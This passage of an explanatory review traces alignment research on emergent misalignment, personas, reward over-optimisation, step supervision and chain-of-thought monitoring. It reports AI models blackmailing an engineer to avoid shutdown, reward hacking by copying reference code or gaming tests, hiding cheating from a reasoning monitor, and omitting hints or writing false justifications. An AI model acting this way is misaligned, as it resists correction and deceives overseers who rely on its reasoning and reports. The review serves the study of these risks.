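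*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to isolating the cause by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one trained on example answers, and one trained further on preference pairs. Its theory is that a base model is calibrated when it can in effect predict how likely each answer is before it starts to write. Post-training can break this calibration. So can a chain of thought, presumably because the answer then depends on reasoning the model hasn't written yet. Reasoning models may therefore have again made the 2022 finding less useful.

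The finding still holds for base models, but most people don't use them. Poor calibration remains a problem in post-trained models, and base models can now help correct it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reduces the miscalibration with more fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset). *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) instead uses the pretrained model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

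### Narrow training that spreads

The wider return to base models began in February 2025 with an experiment on a chat assistant. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with a response that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to praise Nazi ideology and say that AIs should enslave humans, in reply to harmless questions unrelated to code. On a set of selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for the original GPT-4o. The figure was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 after the same fine-tuning.

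They called this emergent misalignment. Training on secure code didn't cause it, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. In that last case the model's answers were identical, so the difference had to lie in what they implied about whoever was writing them.

A second dataset contained only numbers. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned", had it continue number sequences, and deleted the instruction before training another model on the results. This form of context distillation also spread the misalignment, most strongly when the test questions were formatted like the training data.

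Betley and colleagues repeated the insecure-code training on a base model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The trained model answered every question with code, so they embedded the questions in a half-written web application. In that setting, it gave misaligned answers more often than the post-trained version did. They warn against relying on the exact rates, because malicious answers are hard to distinguish from insecure code in this format. The result still shows that insecure-code training can lead to misaligned answers without chat training.

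*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains all this in terms similar to janus's. Pretraining teaches a model many characters, or personas, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each further training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a customer's code is probably malicious, so training on such code shifts the model toward malicious characters in general. If the customer asked for the holes, the example shows only that the Assistant follows instructions.

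Some evidence for this comes from the models' internal activity. Marks and colleagues describe research on GPT-4o that found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that rises after the bad training. Strengthening or weakening it changes how much the model misbehaves. It is also active when the model reads quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes similar patterns for other character traits. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a pretrained model's internal activity on the test questions could predict alignment scores after narrow fine-tuning. They describe the broader correlation between scores before and after fine-tuning only as a potential signal.

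### What models learn from stories about AI

If the Assistant is one of the characters a model learns from its pretraining data, then what people write about AI should affect how the model behaves. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining four 6.9-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training text about AI. One was trained on ordinary web text and one on text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs in high-stakes situations, with the AIs behaving well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

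In the test, each model chose between two actions for an AI assistant, such as making its successor loyal to its developers or secretly loyal to itself. The baseline model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing talk of AI reduced this to 31%, adding stories of bad behaviour raised it to 51%, and adding stories of good behaviour cut it to 9%.

The 9% makes the result look a little better than it is, because the researchers had written thousands of documents about scenarios resembling each of those questions. A second set of questions, for which they wrote no documents, is a fairer test. On those questions, the good stories still cut the rate from 40% to 6%, but the bad stories had no effect. The evidence that good stories lower the rate is therefore much stronger than the evidence that bad stories raise it.

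The benefit persisted after post-training. With a system prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the baseline model chose badly 34% of the time, and the model trained on good stories did so 9% of the time. Surprisingly, the model trained on the bad stories also did better than the baseline. Adding the good stories only in the last 1% of base-model training gave most of the benefit, which weakens the old objection that changing pretraining is too expensive. Training on the good stories lowered general benchmark scores by 2 to 4 percentage points and didn't protect the models against emergent misalignment.

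Those models were far too weak to work as agents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Anthropic's own models in fictional dilemmas where an agent can, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, which Claude 4 models sometimes did. They considered whether training had accidentally rewarded this behavior, and concluded that the main cause was that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats without tools. That was enough for a chat assistant, but when the model worked as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. In one of the tests, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

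Researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which it had behaved well, but the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%. They then used what was essentially Askell's context distillation, generating the responses with extra instructions about honesty and respect for rules and deleting those instructions before training. The new responses included more discussion of the ethics of the situation, and the rate fell to about 3%.

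In the best dataset, a user faced an ethical problem and Claude gave careful advice, so the AI had no dilemma of its own. Three million tokens of this advice brought the rate on the test down to about 1%, matching 85 million tokens of the near-copies, and did better on a broader audit of the model's behaviour. The rate was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

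In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained the base model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories of AIs behaving well, before any chat training. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. They then ran reinforcement learning from several starting points, and the models trained on the documents kept their advantage.

These are a company's tests of its own models, and Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. But they kept the later chat training the same and changed the earlier documents, so it is reasonable to credit the documents with the improvement. Anthropic has since kept working on these early stages, and one of its 2026 projects puts dangerous knowledge in separate modules during pretraining so that developers can switch it off.

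### Credit for the earlier work

Some later researchers knowingly built on the earlier work. Marks and colleagues "claim no originality" and list both janus and Hubinger's paper among their predecessors. They cite Askell's set of 14 conversations as their example of turning a base model into an assistant. Tice and colleagues cite Korbak's work as an earlier attempt to put preferences into pretraining, and write that their paper would not exist without several essays, including janus's.

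*Teaching Claude Why* has a more direct link because some of the same people wrote it. Its authors include Amanda Askell, Evan Hubinger, and Samuel Bowman, and Bowman also worked on the Korbak paper.

Emergent misalignment looks more like a rediscovery. The 42 references in Betley and colleagues' *Nature* article don't include "Simulators", *Conditioning Predictive Models* or Korbak's paper. Betley and colleagues cite Askell's paper for alignment training in general, but for context distillation they cite a 2022 paper by Snell and colleagues. They may have read work they didn't cite, but they describe the initial findings as surprising even to researchers in the field, which suggests that few people were using the simulator picture to make predictions.

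The theory deserves less credit for explaining emergent misalignment after the fact than it would for predicting it. The experiment by Tice and colleagues is better evidence, because the idea that stories about AI might shape AI behaviour was published before they tested it.

### The simulator picture under heavy reinforcement learning

By 2026 many people thought janus had been broadly right. The course that accompanies the RLHF Book describes post-training nearly as janus did, as selecting one default character from many. *Are we aligning the model or just its mask*, a post from March 2026, credits the theory with "compelling empirical support" but leaves open how much of a model's behaviour the character explains.

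Marks and colleagues give an example of how much of the base model remains. When they gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were a line in a programming file instead of writing a poem.

Another result fits less well with the view that the model is a pure simulator. Researchers wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one that it strongly dislikes, and had the model complete the message. In one version, where heads meant the task it liked, the model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. The base model was usually close to even. A pure simulator would not favour either side of the coin, so post-training had changed how the model writes the user's lines as well as the Assistant's.

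Reinforcement learning is the main reason to doubt the persona theory. Networks that start from random numbers can learn to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without seeing any human games, so their pursuit of winning can't come from a character learned from human writing. The more reinforcement learning a language model undergoes, the more room it has to develop something similar. *How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models* calls the persona theory one of the most useful available, but points out that companies are now scaling up reinforcement learning and that much of the serious risk may come from post-training. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* expresses doubt that anyone knows how to make a model grow and learn as a human does.

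Marks and colleagues accept that much more post-training could weaken their model. They add that the model didn't seem to become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, though this is an informed impression that they didn't measure.

The experiments don't settle the matter either. The objection is about long outcome-based training on code and mathematics, which rewards results regardless of the model's character. Tice and colleagues used no outcome-based training. Kutasov and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but on tasks that reward harmless behaviour, which are the least likely to weaken a good character. They don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks encouraged cheating. For now, the simulator picture is well supported for chat assistants and less so for the most heavily trained agents.

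### What these histories can show about cause

The order of events suggests that RLHF covered up what models had learned in pretraining, and that pretraining mattered again once models were used as agents in situations that chat training didn't cover. This is probably right for Claude's blackmail, because Kutasov and colleagues tested the steps. But their experiments explain why a model behaved as it did, not why researchers returned to a subject.

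Emergent misalignment is hard to explain by the arrival of a new kind of model, since it appeared in GPT-4o, an ordinary chat assistant. It was rarer in GPT-3.5 and nearly absent in some weaker recent models, so researchers may have noticed it in 2025 mainly because models had become more capable. The return to pretraining also has another possible explanation. Tice and colleagues credit free tools and data from other groups with making such research far easier to start, though each of their models still took about 20,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. Easier access to pretraining might have revived Korbak's idea even if nobody had built an agent.

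These four lines of research are also a biased sample. They are easy to trace because later researchers returned to them, and a line that disappeared completely would have left no later papers to follow. Their partial recoveries are therefore weak evidence of how often stranded work recovers.

Case histories are better at ruling out explanations than at confirming them. These lines of research probably didn't decline because they were refuted, since base models were still well calibrated in later work, and Tice and colleagues got large effects from changing pretraining on models more than 50 times the size of Korbak's. It is much harder to separate the effect of agents from the effects of larger models and cheaper training, because all three arrived within about two years.

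## Case history: reward models and step-by-step supervision after training moved to checkable answers

RLHF stranded several lines of work on base models. Outcome-based training then did something similar to research on RLHF, because it replaced the reward model in mathematics and code with a program that checks answers. By then, safety researchers had studied how reward models fail, how to reward individual steps of a solution, and how to supervise work that people can't judge.

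### How far a reward model can be trusted

InstructGPT's developers already knew that too much training against a reward model makes answers worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured when this starts. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score.

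They optimised in two ways. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The other method was reinforcement learning. The gold score first rose and then fell, following these two curves:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

$R$ is the gold score, set to 0 for the starting model. The distance $d$ is the square root of $D_{KL}$ between the optimised model and the starting one. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the early gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain as $d$ grows.

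For best-of-$n$, the distance depends only on the number of answers, since $D_{KL} = \log n - (n-1)/n$. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.25, the slope of the curve is $1 - 0.5d$, which reaches zero at $d = 2$, or about 147 answers. The gold score peaks there at 1.0. It is 0.83 with ten answers and falls to 0.66 with 60,000, although the proxy score keeps rising. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

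Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data on up to 1,000 answers, then tested its predictions at 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. A penalty for drifting from the starting model, like the one in InstructGPT's training, didn't raise the gold score available at a given distance from that model. The penalty worked much like stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

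The reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024). Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of preference data. With $M$ comparisons and a limit of $K$ on $D_{KL}$, the achievable gain grows roughly as

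$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

Letting the model drift further therefore stops helping once $K$ reaches about $\log M$. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles $\log M$, which raises the ceiling by only 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with an $R^2$ of 97% to 99%, though a 70-billion-parameter model again took the place of people. If human preferences behave the same way, collecting enough of them to support long training would be expensive.

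### When a program checks the answer

Gao's curves don't carry over directly to a program that compares an answer with the known one. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers that differ from those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were better in that data, for example, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. An exact comparison avoids this problem because it isn't learned from data. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based rewards "resistant to manipulation or exploitation", and DeepSeek's first reasoning experiment used them for 10,400 steps, far more than the company allowed for its preference rewards.

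A gap remains between the score and what the designers wanted. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only the proxy's errors in copying the gold labels, and left out cases where the labels themselves don't reflect what people want. Software tests can have the same flaw.

In *Kevin* (2025), researchers trained models to write fast code for graphics chips. Smaller models often copied the reference code they were supposed to replace. Scoring attempts relative to their group makes this worse on hard problems. If a cheating attempt is the only one of 16 to earn a point, DeepSeek's formula gives it an advantage of +3.87, more than twice what each correct attempt gets when four succeed. A stronger starting model still left the difficult operations to the existing library, so the researchers gave a score of zero to any answer that called the library's functions.

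Developers could fix the checker by adding a rule, whereas they would have to retrain a reward model. Over-optimisation is therefore easier to fix in code, but somebody has to notice the cheating first. The general warning about over-optimisation still applies to reasoning models, while the over-optimisation curves now matter mainly for tasks such as writing, where companies still use learned rewards.

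### Rewarding the steps

Process supervision trains a model by rewarding or correcting individual steps of reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared it with outcome-based training on grade-school word problems, using a 70-billion-parameter model. One version learned from final answers alone, and another learned to imitate full solutions written by people.

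The version trained on outcomes and the version trained by imitation got the final answer wrong at nearly the same rate, 23.5% and 22.3%. They differed more in how often their reasoning contained a mistake when the final answer was correct, which was 19.8% of the time for the outcome-trained version and 11.4% for the other. One solution to a problem about face masks included the claim that there are two days in a day but still reached the right total.

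Uesato and colleagues also had people mark the first major mistake in 1,560 of the model's solutions, and trained a reward model on these step labels. Using it to choose among 96 solutions from the imitation-trained version cut the rate of hidden mistakes to 3.5%. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well, at 4.4%. Oddly, its predictions for single steps agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognising a sound step is easier to learn than working out the final answer. They caution that this may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer.

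These error rates are noisy. They come from 200 problems per model, and one model's rate was 2% counting only the mistakes both raters saw, but 23% counting those either rater saw.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more labels. OpenAI had people mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting reward model, built on the base version of GPT-4, scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct. Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of about 0.90. If one of those steps drops to 0.3, the score falls to about 0.27.

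Choosing solutions by this score solved 78.2% of a 500-problem test set. On exam questions published after the model's training data, step supervision got 72.9%, a reward model trained on outcomes got 63.8%, and taking the most common answer got 61.3%. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer comparison using small models trained on the same solutions. Step supervision did better at every amount of data, though the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people.

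Safety researchers had reasons beyond accuracy to like step supervision. Lightman and colleagues argued that it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse, while a good outcome is only an imperfect sign of good behaviour. Safer methods often reduce performance, a loss called an alignment tax. Here the safer method performed better, which would give companies a selfish reason to adopt it.

Uesato and colleagues also argued that an assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by tampering with their preferences, nudging them toward ones that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action on its merits, they argued, an action earns no reward for changing what users later want. Their experiments didn't test this, because word problems involve no users to manipulate.

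### DeepSeek's reasons for dropping step rewards

DeepSeek tried step rewards while developing R1 but dropped them. *DeepSeek-R1* gives three reasons. General reasoning doesn't divide neatly into steps. Judging whether a step is correct is hard, because automatic labels may be poor and human labelling doesn't scale. And using a model trained to judge steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", while retraining that model takes more compute and complicates the training process.

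This account is consistent with the work of Lightman and colleagues, who used their reward model only to choose among finished solutions and deliberately left out reinforcement learning. DeepSeek agreed that step rewards are good at ranking solutions, but found that they added too little during large-scale reinforcement learning to justify the computation. It published no figures for the comparison and cautioned that its failure doesn't show the approach can't work.

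Other papers describe similar problems. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying several ways of splitting reasoning into steps and scoring them, including using another model as judge. None helped on any of the three model sizes or two datasets tested. A plausible reward for linear algebra also looked quite different from one for logic. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained directly on step scores can exploit flaws in the scorer without reasoning any better.

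Work on step checking continued anyway. Eight months after R1, *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) still described a "critical shift" from outcomes to process. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rewards a model only for judging correctly whether a whole solution is right, and its judgements of single steps improve as a by-product. This resembles the odd result in Uesato's experiment. It also suggests that the hundreds of thousands of handmade labels, the most expensive part of process supervision, are the most stranded part.

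### How rewarding the reasoning became a danger

In the 2022 and 2023 experiments, the steps made up the solution, whereas a reasoning model's chain of thought is separate from its answer. Training purely on outcomes doesn't score the chain of thought, so that text may include things that would be penalized in an answer, such as a plan to cheat, and a monitor can look for them.

In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers gave an agent coding tasks in which it had to make all the tests pass, and used GPT-4o to monitor its reasoning for signs of cheating. One version of the agent lost reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. That version completed more tasks honestly and cheated less than the version without a penalty, but it still cheated, and the monitor missed almost all of the remaining cheating.

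A hypothetical example shows why. Suppose an honest attempt has a 30% chance of earning 1 point, cheating always earns 1 point, and the agent loses 1 point for a flagged thought. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, open cheating earns 0, and hidden cheating earns 1. The penalty makes honest work more rewarding than open cheating, so the agent improves at first. But if it ever happens to cheat without writing down its plan, training will strongly favour that.

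OpenAI advised developers not to put strong pressure on the chain of thought until they understand it better. The monitor in this experiment saw only the reasoning, and one that also read the agent's code might have caught some of the hidden cheating. The bigger limitation is that the researchers penalised signs of bad intent, which gives a model much more to hide than rewarding correct algebra, as Lightman's team had done.

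Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, nevertheless apply the concern to process supervision in general. They say that training a model to use valid steps, keep its reasoning short or avoid offensive text might make the reasoning a less faithful record of how the model decides. The precaution is reasonable, but the evidence for it is much stronger for some kinds of step reward than for others.

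Some researchers worked on both sides of this reversal. Bowen Baker co-wrote *Let's Verify Step by Step*, OpenAI's warning and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Geoffrey Irving co-wrote Uesato's paper and *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Uesato and colleagues had already noted that a model's written reasoning need not match what happens inside the network, especially where the model might deceive.

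Although DeepSeek rejected step rewards, it still put some pressure on the reasoning text when it trained the finished R1. Its safety reward model scored the reasoning along with the answer, and another reward favoured reasoning that stayed in one language. The helpfulness reward was based only on the final summary, to interfere less with the reasoning.

OpenAI adopted a policy against grading chains of thought and then broke it by accident. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* lists several released models that were affected, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, or how well a reader can tell that a model is misbehaving, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's outside assessment, *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, mostly agrees with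 the analysis and notes that Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake. These accidents suggest that a little grading doesn't ruin a chain of thought, but they don't show how much grading would.

### The case for still supervising reasoning

If a model reasons badly about whether to deceive someone, correcting the reasoning might help more than waiting for a bad result. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could substantially improve alignment, and they would let a developer accept a small loss of monitorability for a dramatic improvement in alignment. A firm promise never to supervise a model's reasoning could rule out a better safety method.

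Deliberative alignment is one attempt at this, and *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* describes it as process supervision applied to safety. Developers train the model on examples of reasoning that works through the safety rules, then refine it with reinforcement learning. Training on good examples is closer to Uesato's use of human-written solutions than to penalizing bad reasoning, and it doesn't directly reward the model for evading a monitor.

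OpenAI's own experiment gives the reply some support, since light pressure produced models that were both more capable and better behaved. But it is hard to know when to stop, because a drop in flagged thoughts could mean that the model is cheating less or hiding it more. Developers would need some way to detect cheating besides the monitor before they could safely use the reasoning for training.

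### Supervising work that people can't judge

Step supervision requires someone who can recognise a good step. Uesato and colleagues note that in fields such as chip design this would take detailed expert knowledge, and they expected people to need help from AI systems. Researchers had already proposed ways to provide that help.

In debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find a flaw alone will recognise it once an opponent points it out. In recursive reward modelling, which Leike and colleagues proposed the same year, people use already trained models to help evaluate the next model's work. Gao and colleagues mention this second method as a way to narrow the gap between what raters choose and what they want.

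Researchers studying weak-to-strong generalisation test whether a strong model can learn from a weaker supervisor's flawed labels and outperform that supervisor. They measure how much the strong model closes the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach itself if trained on true answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model reaches 80% with the supervisor's labels but would reach 90% with true answers, it has closed two-thirds of the gap. The model in such tests has no reason to mislead anyone, which may not be true of the future systems the method is meant for.

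Reasoning models made all this less urgent in mathematics and code. A developer can reward a long solution for reaching the known answer, or a program for passing its tests, without understanding how either works. *DeepSeek-R1* predicts that machines will surpass people at any task that a checker can evaluate effectively, however hard people find it.

The same paper reports that two kinds of reward held up well against reward hacking: fixed rules, and a model that compares an answer with a known correct one. The second works for a phrase or a sentence but much less well for long or open-ended writing, where people disagree about what is correct. For tasks without a reliable signal, DeepSeek used examples written by people and kept reinforcement learning short.

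The final round of reinforcement learning still raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on the 2024 AIME rose only from 78.1 to 79.8. But ArenaHard is graded by a model, and DeepSeek had used ArenaHard's prompt format to collect preferences for its reward model, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce answers that model judges score highly.

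Developers can make such judgements more careful. DeepSeek trained the reward model for DeepSeek-V3 on preference data that included the reasoning behind each score, which it says helps reduce reward hacking in some tasks. Rubric rewards split a vague question such as "is this essay good?" into specific criteria, and a model usually grades the response against each one. This should help when the criteria are concrete. But the grader is still a model, so it remains open to the exploitation that DeepSeek warns about. The judge of a debate is also open to it if the debaters train against the judge long enough to learn which false arguments it accepts.

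Research on reward-model over-optimisation and research on supervising difficult work therefore depend on each other more than they did when checkable tasks got most of the attention. "Revived" may be too strong a word for either, since people never stopped asking models for essays and advice. Arb Research still listed debate as a research agenda in its 2025 review.

### Step rewards for agents

An agent may take hundreds of actions before anyone knows whether it succeeded, so a single reward at the end gives little information about which ones helped. Step rewards have therefore returned in a changed form. A line of algebra is right or wrong when the model writes it, but whether opening a file is useful depends on what comes next. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the value of an agent's action "must be estimated from eventual outcomes".

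This removes much of what made step rewards attractive for safety, because the agent's feedback, though more frequent, still comes from outcomes. The argument about tampering depended on people judging each action on its merits. If an action instead scores well because similar actions tended to end in high rewards, manipulating a user also scores well whenever it works.

*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* proposes that a program check each step instead, using the declared types of the step's inputs and outputs. The check needs no human labels and is harder to game than a learned judge. However, it establishes only that a step has the right form, so a command that deletes the wrong file can still pass if it is well-formed.

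Researchers are again training models to judge steps in fields where no program can check the work. *BioPRM* (2026) does this for biology protocols. It judges every step, identifies the type of error and gives a separate verdict on the whole protocol. Similar systems exist for medicine and other sciences, but two benchmarks, ProcessBench and PRMBench, have exposed weaknesses in models trained to check steps. Labeling steps in these fields requires specialists, so the cost that discouraged DeepSeek is probably higher than in mathematics.

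Agents offer one way around the conflict with monitoring, because a developer can reward their actions without grading their reasoning text. Uesato and colleagues had already observed that step feedback can apply to any sequence of actions, and that they graded reasoning steps only because solving a word problem involves no other actions. Rewarding only actions may still affect the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues warn that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so training the output to look good could change the reasoning as well.

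## Experiments on whether written reasoning reflects how a model decided

People who advise against grading a chain of thought assume that the text is worth protecting. But if a model settles on an answer first and then writes plausible reasons for it, monitoring those reasons reveals little about the decision. Faithfulness is the degree to which a chain of thought reflects what produced the answer. Researchers first tested it on chat assistants, with discouraging results, and had reason to try again with reasoning models.

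### The proposal of 2022 and the first tests

In August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out, Tamera Lanham proposed having language models write out their reasoning so that people could oversee it as well as the result. An automated tool would scan the text for plans to deceive people or gain power, and stop the model before it acted on them. This works only if the written reasoning is what led to the answer, so Lanham wanted tests for this and models that would pass them. Lanham also warned that training a model to reason acceptably might teach it to hide its reasoning, which is roughly what OpenAI saw in 2025.

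Turpin and colleagues (2023) found clear failures of faithfulness by planting biases in the prompt, such as a pattern in the worked examples that pointed to a particular answer, or an answer attributed to a supposed expert. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the models' answers followed the bias, but the chain of thought gave a different explanation and did not mention the bias.

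Lanham and colleagues used ordinary questions without traps and changed the model's written reasoning instead of the prompt. Their main model was a 175-billion-parameter chat assistant trained with RLHF. For each question in eight multiple-choice tests, they collected 100 chains of thought, averaging four sentences each.

Researchers first cut the model's written reasoning short after each sentence and made the model answer from what was left. If the answer was the same with no reasoning, the reasoning probably hadn't affected it. They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning and had the model continue from there. In a problem about television ownership, the inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6% and chose 4.67% from the answer choices, although the right answer was 7.2%, so it had evidently used the altered reasoning.

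On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, the chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time and raised accuracy from 28% to 43%. On three sets of school science questions, it changed the answer less than 10% of the time. The model already got 82% to 96% of those questions right without reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also tested two subtler explanations for why written reasoning might help. Extra text might help only by giving the network more computation before it answers, so they replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, which did not raise accuracy. The wording might also carry hidden information, so they had a language model paraphrase the reasoning, and accuracy stayed about the same.

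Larger models relied less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight tests, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the one with 175 billion. Larger models also relied less on the text when doing addition, while models of any given size relied on it more for harder sums. This was a problem for oversight, since the largest models need it most. But the results suggested that models use the text when they can't get the answer without it.

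Lanham and colleagues had no independent way to see how the model reached its answers, so each test could rule out only one kind of failure. Even a model that depends on its written reasoning may leave out other influences on its answer, as the models in Turpin's experiment did.

### Reasoning as working memory

The chat assistants in these tests wrote out their reasoning because they were prompted to. Korbak and colleagues point out that this reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as the rest of an assistant's output.

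Outcome-based training doesn't score the chain of thought, so it removes most of this pressure as long as developers add no other rewards. Korbak and colleagues compare the chain of thought to the network's internal activity, which training also shapes only through its contribution to the final answer.

Their second argument is about the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer processes text in a fixed stack of layers. Information passes from earlier layers to later ones, and from one token's computation to those of later tokens, but never from later layers back to earlier ones. A later layer's result can reach the earlier layers only if the model writes a token and then reads it.

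Suppose a network has 60 layers, each layer can carry out one step, and a problem needs 300 steps that each depend on the one before. The network can do at most 60 steps per pass, so it needs at least five passes, with intermediate results written in the text between them. Real networks don't divide their work so neatly, but they too can do only a limited number of sequential steps per pass, so for hard enough problems a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory.

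People also have to be able to understand what the model writes, and a model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code. Korbak and colleagues think current models don't do this by default, because they learn in pretraining to use language much as people do. They warn that large amounts of outcome-based training, which doesn't reward readable text, could weaken this tendency. Networks that reason in internal numbers instead of words might not need the text.

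Korbak and colleagues call this need for text "necessity" and distinguish it from "propensity", a model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't have to. A model that writes "Let's hack" before a simple cheat may not have needed the words. Propensity is useful to a monitor, but training that rewards short reasoning could reduce it, and a model that learns someone is reading might suppress it. Necessary reasoning is harder to suppress, because a model that stops writing it can no longer do the task.

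Even then, the incriminating part of the reasoning might be short enough to happen inside the network, leaving only innocent-looking steps in the text. Korbak and colleagues also leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning. They think sabotage and a model's attempts to copy itself elsewhere probably do, because both involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. But an agent that already controls something important might need only one command to cause serious harm.

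The evaluation organisation METR reached a similar position in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), which calls consistent faithfulness a very high bar that most safety work may not need and treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad for memory and planning. This view helps explain the results on chat assistants, where the science questions were so easy for the largest model that it had little use for a scratchpad.

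### How often models mention a planted hint

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested reasoning models with planted biases. They added six types of hint to multiple-choice questions, including an opinion about the answer and metadata that contained it (design described in Young, 2026, *Lie to Me*). When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its chain of thought 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

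These percentages are easy to misread, as a hypothetical example shows. A model answers 100 questions without hints, then answers each again with a hint that points to a different answer. It switches to the hinted answer on 40 questions, and the researchers set aside the other 60. The chain of thought mentions the hint in 10 of the 40 switches, so the score is 10/40, or 25%. The remaining 75% refers only to those 40 switches, so the model left out an influence on 30 of the 100 questions.

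Another model that switched on only 4 questions and mentioned the hint once would also score 25%, although hints swayed it a tenth as often. A model that ignored every hint would have no score. The measure also counts every switch as caused by the hint, but a model asked the same question twice sometimes changes its answer for no clear reason.

Chen and colleagues also rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, a simple form of reward hacking. Young reports that the models mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026), they often wrote false justifications for the wrong answers. A monitor looking for stated intentions would have missed almost all of this cheating. But the hint contained the answer, so the models didn't need to plan. In Korbak's terms this was a failure of propensity, so it is weak evidence about misbehaviour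 that a model has to work out in writing.

*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) found that ordinary outcome-based training made the models more faithful at first, but the improvement soon levelled off. Drawing on several studies, the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that reasoning models are still more faithful than the non-reasoning models they are built on, though far from perfectly so.

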